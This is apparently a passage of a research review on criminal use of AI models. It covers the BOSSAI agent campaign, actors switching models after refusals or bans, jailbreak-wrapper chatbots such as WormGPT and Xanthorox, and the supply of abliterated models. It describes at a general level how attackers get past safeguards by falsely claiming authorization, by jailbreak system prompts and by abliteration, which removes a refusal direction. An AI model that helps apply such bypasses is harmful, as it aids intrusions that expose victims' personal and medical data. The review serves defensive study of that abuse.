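The operator of a system called BOSSAI had much more trouble with hosted models. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a lone operator based in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that Acronis found the campaign through what looked like a misconfigured development server. The server held more than 90,000 files, including chat histories, attack tools, victims' data and about 9 gigabytes of logs. The operator connected more than 10 models to hacking tools and gave the agents their tasks through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered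 malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

Some agents built and maintained the system while others scanned for weaknesses and attacked. Commercial models helped with the building but resisted every prompt to find or exploit a flaw in a target. Several required proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator gave none. Chinese open-weight commercial models also refused, and their responses included lectures on cyber law.

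The operator then switched to abliterated models on machines under their own control. These complied with requests, but Acronis found them less effective and short of computing power. They made frequent mistakes and overwhelmed the operator with output. The operator had instructed the agents not to interrupt with questions, and the agents skipped a Honduran military base that they classed as out of scope. The campaign still took personal and medical data from universities and emergency services. The data from Taipei included heart readings and video from ambulances.

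The companies behind the hosted models could have seen somebody building a network of agents, asking for help with attacks and getting refusals. Their records would make it look as if the safeguards had worked, and to some extent they had, but a refusal by a model doesn't mean that anyone at the company has examined the account. The break-ins went ahead with models whose developers couldn't see how they were being used. Acronis found the case through the exposed server, without needing a warning from a provider.

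Hosted models may have become much stricter since the attacks that OALABS Research uncovered, which could explain part of the difference, but the two attackers also made different arguments. The attacker in the OALABS case claimed to have authorization, and the models mostly accepted this. The BOSSAI operator could not or would not supply any proof, and Acronis doesn't know how the models would have responded to a forged letter from a client.

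### Switching without a ban

Some operators have made switching models so easy that they need little reason to do it. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, reconstructs one campaign from five directories that the operator had left open on the internet. Hunt.io linked the directories mainly through a proxy address that appeared in all of them. The operator's software assigned reconnaissance, break-ins and report writing to separate agents. It had five model profiles, covering Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, and the operator could change profiles without rewriting the task. In the most serious intrusion, the operator ran commands on the systems of a district government in China and obtained health records. A ban by one provider would disable only one or two of the profiles, and the rest of the system would keep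 running.

Two of the profiles connected directly to official services in China, one for DeepSeek and one for Qwen. The other three used private relays, which would make it harder for a provider to tell who sent the requests. An operator who switches from Claude to DeepSeek's own service leaves records with DeepSeek, which investigators might obtain. People often overlook this and assume that switching to an open-weight model hides the operator's activity.

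Attackers also change accounts to save money or hide. Anthropic found that affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group stole API keys from their victims and switched their own attacks to those keys, in one case for about three weeks. Another group, GTG-50020, obtained keys for several providers by tricking an AI vendor's testing system, then automatically used the victim's keys instead of its own. An attacker may switch to stolen keys even when their own account still works. When activity on that account stops, the provider could easily conclude that the attacker has stopped or gone to a competitor.

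Users may not know which model they are using either. GTG-50021, a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. A criminal who bought such access might boast in a forum about hacking with Claude, though Anthropic would have no record of the requests.

### Whether bans stop actors or move them

Displacement happens when an actor continues their work with another model because a ban or refusal blocked them from using the first. To establish it, an investigator would have to identify the same actor on both models and show that the second took over the blocked work after the ban or refusal. It would also help to know how many actors added a second model in the same months without being banned, since many people try several models for legitimate work and criminals presumably do too.

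Measuring what share of banned actors move to another model or provider is harder still, because it requires following a whole group of them, including those who give up. Attacks that were never carried out leave no files to recover, so cases based on recovered files will tend to overstate displacement. Providers' records tend to understate it, because an actor who moves to a private model disappears from them.

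The best evidence of actors switching models concerns switches that follow refusals. In the BOSSAI case, one set of files documents both the refusals and the switch to abliterated models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis of prompt logs and other files attackers left behind, describes a similar case. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. The model kept resisting, so the operator switched to an uncensored one, which complied. The operator's agent later copied one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

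The campaign against Japan's prime minister is a less clear example. It went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the people running it may have finished the plan themselves instead of asking another model.

There is less evidence on bans. The reseller whom Anthropic banned returned to Claude within days, and the people behind Stop News went back to ChatGPT. OpenAI says that large scam centers very often respond to a disruption by trying to start again with slightly different behavior. These cases show that bans often fail to make people quit, and they suggest that some banned actors find it easier to open new accounts than to switch models, or prefer the original model. Exposure may also have changed Stop News' methods. According to the French agency VIGINUM, the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after Meta and OpenAI reported on it. But it later started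 using other companies' video tools.

A2Z is the only case in which a banned actor appeared at another AI company, and the order of events is uncertain. None of these cases documents an actor being banned by one provider and then taking the same work to a competitor.

Many attackers may never have needed to switch models or providers. Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, and that attackers often got past them simply by saying that they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition. The hackers in its logs used mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that most criminals have already switched to open-weight models. It is weaker than it looks, though, because Cisco Talos worked largely from files that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on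 a computer. Someone who used only a private model through other software would have been less likely to appear in the sample.

A ban or refusal can still help if the actor moves to a less capable model. The BOSSAI operator lost time to the replacement models' mistakes. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, a September 2026 test by a company that sells decoys for catching intruders, found a similar disadvantage in simulated attacks on a cloud system. The original Qwen3.8-27B gained administrator rights in 20.5% of its runs, and abliterated versions did so in 2.3%. With 82 runs in all, those rates work out to 8 successes in 39 attempts and 1 in 43, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The operator in the Telegram case doesn't seem to have been held back in this way. Any disadvantage should also shrink as open-weight models improve, at least for attacks that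 don't need the best model available.

Police action against malware gives some idea of how criminals move between services when one is shut down. Uren recounts how the password-stealing program Rhadamanthys gained customers as police shut down its competitors, until police shut it down too in November 2025 and its customers had to look for alternatives again. The security company Proofpoint noted that the criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods. Other malware services were back within three to six months of a takedown. Researchers can follow such moves because malware leaves recognizable code on victims' machines, but a phishing email seldom contains a reliable trace of the model that wrote it.

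### How companies put the pieces together

Companies publish reports like the one that exposed the A2Z link, and they also exchange information privately. OpenAI passed technical details from all three of its cyber cases in October 2025 to industry partners. It has also traded information about scammers with Meta, and each company's information led to further investigations and enforcement. This helps because OpenAI can see scammers composing messages, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can see the accounts and groups they use to reach victims.

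Microsoft and Anthropic had different information about a Russian espionage case. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's September report covered the same technique and also described AI's role in the operation. In another case, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project's reporting confirmed who was involved.

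Sharing of this kind usually starts after someone has recognized a threat. The hacker in the OALABS Research case ran Claude and Codex on the same server, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs may well contain the same network address. But neither company had a reason to ask the other unless it already suspected him, and ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions gave them little reason to suspect him.

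Without information from other companies, a provider can only guess how far its own cases apply elsewhere. In its original account of GTG-1002, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude but thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models. That was a reasonable guess, and records from OpenAI or Google could help test it. For an operation like BOSSAI, pooled records might reveal that one person had received refusals from several companies' models, but they would not include the work that the operator then gave to the abliterated models.

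## Criminal chatbots and the models behind them

An attacker whose requests keep being refused can buy access to a criminal chatbot instead of setting up an uncensored model as the BOSSAI operator did. Sellers on forums, Telegram and ordinary websites offer chatbots that supposedly answer anything. Researchers who have examined these products have mostly found that they run on somebody else's model, often a hosted one whose provider receives every request. Many sellers claim instead that they built the AI themselves and keep no records, which, if true, would prevent AI companies from seeing any of this trade.

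### WormGPT and the sellers who took its name

The first famous criminal chatbot, WormGPT, ran on an open-weight model. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), written for the security company Cato Networks, traces its history. A seller using the name "Last" announced WormGPT on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June. It used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up about 12 gigabytes, so one gaming graphics card could have run it. Access cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

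WormGPT's seller claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further) on confidential data. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, this data allegedly included malware, exploit descriptions and phishing templates. In TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, a 2024 market review, researchers at the security company Trend Micro recalled that WormGPT was the only criminal product they had found that looked like a real model trained on malicious data. The others looked like scams or half-finished projects.

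On August 8, 2023, the journalist Brian Krebs published the name of the person behind "Last", and WormGPT closed the same day. Its makers blamed the media attention. The business had been small. *Malla*, a study of malicious AI services (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and counted 84 payments to them, worth $28,325, between July 20 and September 12, 2023. Some of those buyers may have received nothing, because the period runs five weeks past the closure and the researchers never received access when they paid for WormGPT.

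Other sellers soon took over the name. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a Trend Micro review of the market at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots called WormGPT and thought it extremely unlikely that any were connected to the original. One website using the name asks for investment in a new unrestricted model and claims to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure that Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted. The number of products called WormGPT is therefore a poor guide to how many criminal models exist.

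### How researchers identify the model

Simonovich gained access to two of the later WormGPTs. A BreachForums user called xzin0vich advertised one in October 2024, and a user called keanu advertised the other in February 2025. Both worked through Telegram, where xzin0vich's channel had about 7,500 members. Simonovich got each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a seller places before every conversation.

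Keanu's chatbot answered that it ran on Grok, a hosted model from xAI, and its instructions were to ignore Grok's safeguards. A few days later, Simonovich extracted a different set of instructions, including one from the seller not to reveal them. The instructions in xzin0vich's chatbot mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. That chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral, such as sending each token through two of the model's sub-networks.

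A model's statements about its own identity are weak evidence, because models sometimes repeat claims from other models' text in their training data. Mixtral's design is also public, so another model could describe it. The seller's instructions are better evidence, because Xzin0vich wrote them to control the model and had little reason to name Mixtral unless the product used it, at least at the time.

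Lin and colleagues had firmer evidence of the models behind several products in the Malla study. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed they sent requests to two older OpenAI models, Davinci-003 and Davinci-002. EscapeGPT's network traffic included the name of GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model. To check EscapeGPT and two other uncertain cases, the researchers trained a program to recognize a model from its answers. They put 20 malicious coding requests to six candidate models, repeated them at different settings and collected 15,114 replies.

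The program's precision and recall were both 0.87, so it recognized roughly 87% of each model's replies and was right in roughly 87% of its identifications. It matched EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, DarkGPT to Davinci-003 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an altered version of one of Meta's open-weight models. These results agreed with the other clues. But the program can only choose among six models, so it would misidentify any product that ran on a different one.

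Xanthorox was far from what its seller described. The seller claimed that it ran custom models on private servers, without any outside AI company. In 2025, SC Media reported that it could supposedly work offline, based on what the security company SlashNext had seen in screenshots and the developer's videos. SC Media noted that if the claims were true, Xanthorox would be harder to detect and take down than a wrapper.

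Trend Micro's researchers then tried the product and described the results in TrendAI's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Its system prompt was largely a jailbreak, which a seller who supposedly controlled the model should not have needed. When the researchers asked several times what model it ran on, the chatbot answered that it was Gemini Pro, which only Google hosts. Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. This is the strongest identification of the model behind any of these products, because Google could check its own records. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group added that Xanthorox combined several commercial AI products with free open-source tools, including the hacking framework Hexstrike AI.

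### Four kinds of criminal chatbot

Sellers of criminal chatbots can write a wrapper for a hosted or open-weight model, run an altered model themselves, or take the buyer's money and deliver nothing.

| Kind | Examples | Who could notice the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper on a hosted model | Keanu's WormGPT (Grok), Xanthorox (Gemini and others), BadGPT (GPT-3.5) | The model's provider |
| Wrapper on an open-weight model | Xzin0vich's WormGPT (Mixtral) | Whoever runs the model, which may be the seller, a hosting company or the developer |
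| Altered model run by the seller | The original WormGPT (GPT-J) | The seller, and to a small extent a company that rents out the server |
| Fraud on buyers | FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, when researchers tried to buy them in 2023 | The buyers |

FraudGPT may belong in two rows of the table. In the Malla study, researchers paid for it and never received access, and other buyers called it a scam. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by a security company, describes FraudGPT as a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models, used mainly for phishing pages and scam scripts. Rapid7 doesn't explain how it established this. Both accounts could be right, since the product has changed over the years and anyone can sell something under its name.

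KawaiiGPT is also hard to classify, for a different reason. It appeared in July 2025 as a free program on GitHub, and Unit 42 often set it up in less than five minutes in its tests. Its maker presents it as a custom model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho say it relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, so it wraps both hosted and open-weight models. In an update to users that Unit 42 reproduces, the maker mentions running costs and work involving Grok and Claude, which is also consistent with a wrapper.

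One of the best-documented paid products, WormGPT 4, went on sale around September 2025. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers when Unit 42 checked. The sellers neither confirm nor deny that they use a jailbroken model. Rapid7 says recent products under the WormGPT name are often simple wrappers around models such as Grok or Mixtral, so WormGPT 4 probably is too, but nobody has published a firm identification of its underlying model.

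Prices are a poor guide to what a buyer gets. In 2023 DarkGPT cost 78 cents for 50 messages and Evil-GPT cost $10, while BLACKHATGPT, which was never delivered, cost $199 a month. Xanthorox costs $300 a month, and its advanced package costs $2,500 a year. Rapid7 treats current prices only as rough indications because they shift with takedowns, fraud and rebranding.

Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure at the end of 2025. Most sellers offered "jailbreak-as-a-service", which is access to a commercial model along with a way around its refusals. This makes economic sense because training a competitive model from scratch costs far more than writing a jailbreak. But their finding does not rule out sellers who download an existing model and run it themselves. Cato Networks has described one such product, Nytheon AI, which combines several open-weight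 models for coding, summarizing and reading images. Buyers reach it through the anonymous Tor network.

### What a model's developer could detect

A wrapper on a hosted model may be easier for the provider to find than a single attacker, because the seller's instructions accompany every buyer's requests and the same jailbreak text may appear thousands of times. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich says that xAI could in theory recognize these instructions and revoke the seller's keys, though the seller could then change them. With Mixtral, sellers can run the model themselves, so Mistral AI has no access to revoke. Neither company answered The Record's questions.

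Google disabled all the Xanthorox accounts and projects it had identified. It told Trend Micro that it had investigated "claims" about the product. Trend Micro had sent Google its findings, so outsiders may have alerted Google to a customer it had not recognized as malicious. The ban may not have ended the business. Rapid7 still listed Xanthorox and its prices in June 2026, and a product that uses several AI companies can continue after losing access to one of them.

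The risk of detection may also limit what sellers offer. Xanthorox's seller forbids buyers to make phishing sites or copies of banks' websites and threatens to close the accounts of those who do. Trend Micro's researchers think the product also lacked internet access because Google might have noticed and blocked such use. That is plausible, but the product had a switch for internet access that only produced an error message, so the feature may have been broken.

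A provider can shut down a wrapper without knowing it exists. On January 4, 2024, OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 as part of its normal replacement of old models, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. Nobody can retire GPT-J in this way because its weights are public.

Stolen keys make a wrapper harder to trace. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers regularly harvest keys from One API and New API, two programs popular in countries that censor AI services, and that others resell the keys. If a seller runs a chatbot on such keys, the provider could still recognize a repeated jailbreak, but it can't find the seller by looking up the account owners.

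An attack that uses Xanthorox while it runs on Gemini counts toward Google's coverage, even if the buyer believes that the chatbot is private.

### How many services the Malla study found

The Malla study is often cited for its count of 212 malicious AI services, only 14 of which were products on criminal markets. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 that advertised malicious AI services. They obtained nine of the 14 products, two as free samples and seven by paying. By March 2024, only four of the nine still worked.

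The other 198 were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can add instructions to an existing model and share the result. The researchers searched for suspicious descriptions and sent each chatbot malicious requests three times. They counted a chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer. That is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot will help, but it doesn't show that a criminal ever used the chatbot.

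Only two of the 198 chatbots ran on an open-weight model, Pygmalion-13B. The rest used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those companies received the requests, but mixed in with all the other traffic from Poe and FlowGPT. The researchers reported the chatbots to both websites in late 2023. In March 2024, 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available.

### The supply of uncensored models

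Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, measured how many uncensored models a seller or attacker could download from Hugging Face. They couldn't test every model on the site. It had more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing them all on one computer would take over 13 years. Many descriptions also omit whether the model has safeguards.

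The researchers got around this by tracing how models descend from one another. If somebody takes a model that seldom refuses and trains it further on harmful answers, the new model will probably seldom refuse either, even if its description doesn't say so. The researchers gathered 17,104 candidate models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and 1,309 training datasets. They then drew a graph linking each model or dataset to the ones its maker used to create it.

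A neural network then classified the models using this graph. It uses each model's description and those of its neighbors, and learns during training how much weight to give each neighbor. The researchers trained and tested it on 2,436 models whose descriptions made clear whether they were uncensored, as half of them were. It correctly classified 98.9% of these models when they were held out of training, and it identified 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored.

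To check the result, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models from that group and 22 models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a known refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the models with safeguards. The researchers judged all 84 to be uncensored, though on these figures many of them still refuse fairly often.

The total of 11,598 overstates the variety of models. About three quarters of them, 8,647, are compressed copies of other models, made to fit on smaller computers, which leaves fewer than 3,000. The total also includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model. Developers use it for all sorts of purposes, so its popularity is not evidence of crime.

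Most of the altered models aren't for hacking either. Makers described 413 of the 11,598 as suitable for offensive cybersecurity and 807 as suitable for unrestricted coding, compared with 3,446 for sexual role-play and similar uses. But an attacker needs only one good model, and removing them all would be difficult. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models as not suitable for all audiences, and about a third were also available on other platforms.

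Abliteration accounted for 548 of the models. It works because a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its internal activity, a pattern that appears when the model is about to decline. A script finds this direction by comparing the model's activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, then changes the weights, without further training, so that the model can no longer produce the pattern. In the researchers' tests, abliterated models answered 68% of harmful requests, while the originals answered 12.5%.

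The count of 548 dates from mid-2025. In 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 entries for "abliterated" on Hugging Face. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the search would also return compressed copies, which the researchers put in a separate category. Still, the supply has clearly grown, and nobody needs a criminal seller to get these models.

The evidence linking these models to criminal services is much weaker. The researchers found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, of which 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also classed 14 of 229 open-source programs on GitHub as malicious, but all 14 were for role-play or stories, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. Most of the other GitHub programs were harmless tools that people run on their own computers. The paper's summary mentions hundreds of malicious applications, but only the 10 web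 applications were for offensive cyber use, and at least one of those, WhiteRabbitNeo, is marketed as a product for security work.

The researchers also searched three criminal forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a private alternative to products such as WormGPT, sometimes including a script.

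The forum listings do not reliably identify the model a product uses. Lin and colleagues cite an advertisement as evidence that EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J, although the earlier Malla study had found GPT-3.5 in the product's traffic. OpenAI could have seen users' requests only if the product ran on GPT-3.5.

### Whether the products are better than their base models

The seller of a criminal chatbot could add capability by training the model to know more about hacking, or by connecting it to tools that let it do more with what it knows. To test properly whether the training added capability, researchers would give the same tasks to the product and to its base model with the refusals removed. No published test does quite this, but together the tests suggest that sellers mainly remove refusals.

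In a test by Trend Micro, the criminal chatbot Xanthorox wrote a clear and effective program for running hidden code and a good tool for disguising JavaScript. It didn't know about fairly recent software flaws, had no collection of criminal material to consult and couldn't search the internet. The researchers concluded that the seller's fine-tuning had only removed safeguards and given the chatbot a flirtatious personality, and that its strength depended entirely on the underlying model. They had to rely on the chatbot's own account of its training, but its weak knowledge of recent flaws supports their conclusion.

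Three of the products in the Malla study ran on GPT-3.5. When asked for malicious code, EscapeGPT produced some in 78% of its replies, BadGPT in 35% and XXXGPT in 14%. Code that could be compiled into a working program appeared in 67% of all EscapeGPT's replies, 22% of BadGPT's and 5% of XXXGPT's. Since the model was the same, or nearly so, most of the difference probably came from how well each jailbreak worked. Evil-GPT cost $10 and performed much better than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month.

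None of the nine products was much use against a specific target. When asked to exploit two known flaws in the call-center software VICIdial, they produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. The researchers also tried all 39 compilable exploit programs, including some written for a third flaw, on training software with deliberate weaknesses, and seven succeeded. The chatbots could therefore write simple attacks of a general type but couldn't adapt them to a real system.

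The criminal chatbots' phishing emails were no more convincing than older ones written before GPT-3.5. The researchers showed 83 people a mixture of both kinds and genuine emails. People recognized 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing and 69% of the older ones. The participants saw no sender addresses and also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, so the test is better evidence about the wording than about how often such an attack would succeed. The test also predates today's models, which write much better.

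Unit 42 got similar results when it tested newer products in late 2025. WormGPT 4 wrote a ransom note and a working script that encrypts all the PDF files on a computer, and KawaiiGPT wrote scripts for moving between machines and stealing emails. Unit 42 says these tools seriously lower the barrier to crime, but it calls the ransomware script rudimentary and says that KawaiiGPT's script for moving between machines adds nothing hugely novel. Such scripts could save a beginner a lot of time, though an experienced programmer could write them without help.

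In early 2025 the security company Forescout compared criminal products with other models by giving over 50 models four tasks from standard datasets and hacking exercises. The Infosecurity Magazine article *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* explains that some tasks required finding a flaw in a short piece of code and others required writing a working attack on a vulnerable program. Commercial models did best. According to CISO2CISO, Forescout collected 23 models from criminal forums and Telegram but could use only 11. For ethical reasons it tested only free versions, so a paid product might have done better.

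The 11 criminal models did not, as a group, beat the ordinary commercial ones, which suggests that criminal training doesn't add much skill. According to Forescout's 2026 follow-up, 93% of all the models in the earlier test had failed to develop an exploit. The 16 open-source models that were described as security-trained and had few or no safeguards did worst of all. In a small test by Tracebit, abliterated Qwen models did worse than the original in simulated attacks, which suggests that removing refusals can even reduce skill somewhat.

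Connecting tools to a chatbot is a more promising way for a seller to add something. A chatbot connected to Hexstrike AI or a similar program can run a scan and react to the result, while a plain chatbot can only describe one. But Xanthorox's tools are free and open-source, so its seller saves buyers the setup but gives them nothing exclusive. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, says in CSO that many open-source and commercial models can already find and exploit flaws when connected to the right software. His team has also seen more attackers on forums turn to such models instead of the "underground" ones.

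The weak results of 2023 and 2025 no longer show what a wrapper can do. In Forescout's 2026 tests, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, every model completed the tasks on finding flaws and half could produce working exploits on their own. A seller can often switch a wrapper to a newer model by changing a few lines of code, without training anything. Buyers then get the new model's skills to the extent that the jailbreak still works.

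## Studies of cybercrime forums

Forescout's team read criminal forums and noticed attackers moving from "underground" models to ordinary ones. Forums can reveal such a change because people there discuss any tool, whoever made it and wherever it runs. In the same thread, one person may ask how to get around ChatGPT's refusals and another may recommend running DeepSeek at home, which would keep the requests out of any provider's records.

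Posts also contain prices, complaints and people's reasons for choosing a tool, which seldom appear in prompts. But posts are weaker evidence of what people did, since a member may boast about malware that doesn't work or say nothing about working malware.

### How researchers collect and read posts

Researchers usually collect posts with a program that visits a forum and saves its pages. This produces too much text to read in full, so they search it for threads about AI and read a sample. They label each passage with a short code, such as "skepticism" or "asks for a jailbreak", and group the codes into themes. Each step can affect the result.

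For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with the security company Flare, which copies posts from about 170 forums. Flare's search tool, which uses a language model, found 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 on AI and its malicious uses. The researchers read summaries of these threads and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 21 forums. They left out pornographic images, supposed AI trading schemes and plain lists of tools, among other things. They then coded the remaining threads by hand.

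Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments for AI terms. The posts and comments were written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine hacking and fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor network. AI terms appeared in 1,102 of them, or 0.3%, and all but 83 of these came after ChatGPT's release. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the 1,102, while the communities for attacking banks and laundering money had eight posts and comments between them. Sundriyal and colleagues can't tell whether AI is of little use to bank fraudsters and launderers, whether it hasn't reached them yet, or whether they use it but don't discuss it in a semi-public place.

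The list of terms includes Llama and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, but not DeepSeek, Qwen or Mistral. A post about running DeepSeek at home would therefore count only if it also contained another term on the list.

A forum's most active members also have a large influence on any such study. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts wrote 48.4% of the content. Some active members may be security analysts posing as offenders, who have to post regularly to keep their access. Dupont and colleagues give this as a limitation of their data, and add that offenders may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves.

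### The Vibercrime study

The largest of these studies, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), three researchers connected with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* It compares what they found on forums with two imagined futures. In the "stand-alone complex", a name taken from a Japanese science fiction series, one person uses AI agents to do the work of a whole criminal gang. In "vibercrime", a more modest change, criminals get help with programming and office work, but their trade stays organized much as it was. That name comes from "vibe coding", which means asking a model for software in ordinary language without paying much attention to the code.

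The study uses CrimeBB, the centre's collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years. A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model" found 808,526 threads. Of these, 97,895 began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the last is from December 2025. Many of them have little to do with AI, since "model" and "prompt" are common words.

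A program then grouped similar threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. But when the researchers checked the program on six boards devoted to AI, it failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic.

Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads. They picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and an open-weight model running on their own computers picked the other 2,603. About 80% of the model's picks were relevant, but reading only those would have been misleading. The researchers had asked for discussions of vibe coding and got long, detailed ones, while the random threads showed that other uses of AI were far more common. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

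Hughes and colleagues found most adoption in high-volume schemes that earn very little each time. Members used models to fill blogs that exist only to collect advertising money, write e-books, run social media bots, chat with the victims of romance scams and commit trivial kinds of click fraud. These schemes still took a lot of manual work and often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. AI had also damaged some of them. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from the blogs, and romance scammers complained that potential victims now preferred chatbots.

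The evidence on logistics is less clear. Hughes and colleagues list logistics in their conclusion among the areas where criminals have adopted AI, but up to the end of 2025 they found almost no discussion of agents that set up servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or turn stolen goods into cash. Most of the logistics they did find involved bots, mass messages and getting fake accounts past identity checks.

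They found even less adoption in hacking itself, and no credible account of a model finding a new software flaw or making malware meaningfully better. Skilled programmers saved time on routine code. Beginners often couldn't recognize or fix a model's mistakes, and were better off with the ready-made scripts that already circulate on forums.

Hughes and colleagues think people overstate the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack. Forum members who discussed criminal chatbots mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future or complained that the code didn't work. Hardly anyone reported learning to hack from one. Newcomers also seemed to value the company and status a forum offers as much as the knowledge, and they disliked the idea of talking to an AI instead.

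The complaints about bad code are good evidence about the chatbots of the time. The argument about companionship is weaker because it comes from people who chose to join a forum. People who are happy to learn alone from a chatbot have much less reason to join a forum, so they are probably missing from the data.

CrimeBB also leaves out invitation-only groups. Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap. Some of their 21 forums vet members, and the researchers rated almost a third of the threads as technically advanced. They too found a great deal of doubt about AI-written malware. They concluded that criminal use in the first half of 2025 was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", led by a small group of innovators. Because the two studies agree, the Cambridge result is less likely to simply reflect unskilled forums, at least up to the middle of 2025.

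Hughes and colleagues updated their paper in August 2026 with threads up to July 10. They found that forum members had been adopting Claude for coding on a large scale since January, much as legitimate programmers had. Beginners still complained that they got nothing useful without expertise, and many people finished a project with AI but then couldn't make money from it. However, the update rests on a close reading of only 575 threads, and a language model picked 548 of them, so it may share the bias that the researchers found in their first sample.

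They conclude that up to mid-2026 there was no evidence of major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime. Individuals can still do serious harm without changing how the trade works, as the hacker in the OALABS Research case did by breaking into companies with Claude and Codex.

### Talk about open-weight models

Dupont and colleagues counted the legal AI tools that members named in 61 threads. ChatGPT came up in 32 threads, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Llama in 6 and Mistral in 5. Open-weight models were therefore a substantial part of the discussion by mid-2025, but the count doesn't show how many people ran these models privately, because someone who writes about DeepSeek may mean the company's own chat service.

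Members liked open-weight models because they seemed to have fewer restrictions and because nobody could monitor a copy on their own machine. Experienced members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one advised others to treat every chat with an AI as a police interview. But some thought that a model on a gaming computer was far too weak for serious work. Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks for hosted models often stopped working within a week, so members shared jailbreaks for offline models, which don't change, even though those models were slower and worse. The complaint about quality applies much less now that people can download models such as GLM-5.3.

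Security companies' reviews suggest that hosted models still get most attention. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) analyzed over 7,400 posts and found that more than 77% were about avoiding the restrictions on public AI models. These posts also cover open-weight models, since BI.ZONE links a surge in them partly to the release of DeepSeek-V3.2. ReliaQuest found that most actors manipulate or jailbreak existing models, or switch to uncensored open-weight ones, instead of building their own.

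Hosted models probably account for a smaller share of use than of forum posts. People who rely on them have to keep returning to the forum for new jailbreaks, accounts or stolen keys, while someone with a working uncensored model has much less to ask about.

None of these studies measured discussion of named open-weight models over time. Hughes and colleagues tracked mentions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Codex and Perplexity, which people mostly use through a company's service. They found that mentions of Claude grew steadily, then rose rapidly in early 2026. Tracking mentions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in the same way would show much more about the move to private use.

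### Flashpoint's claim of a move to private tools

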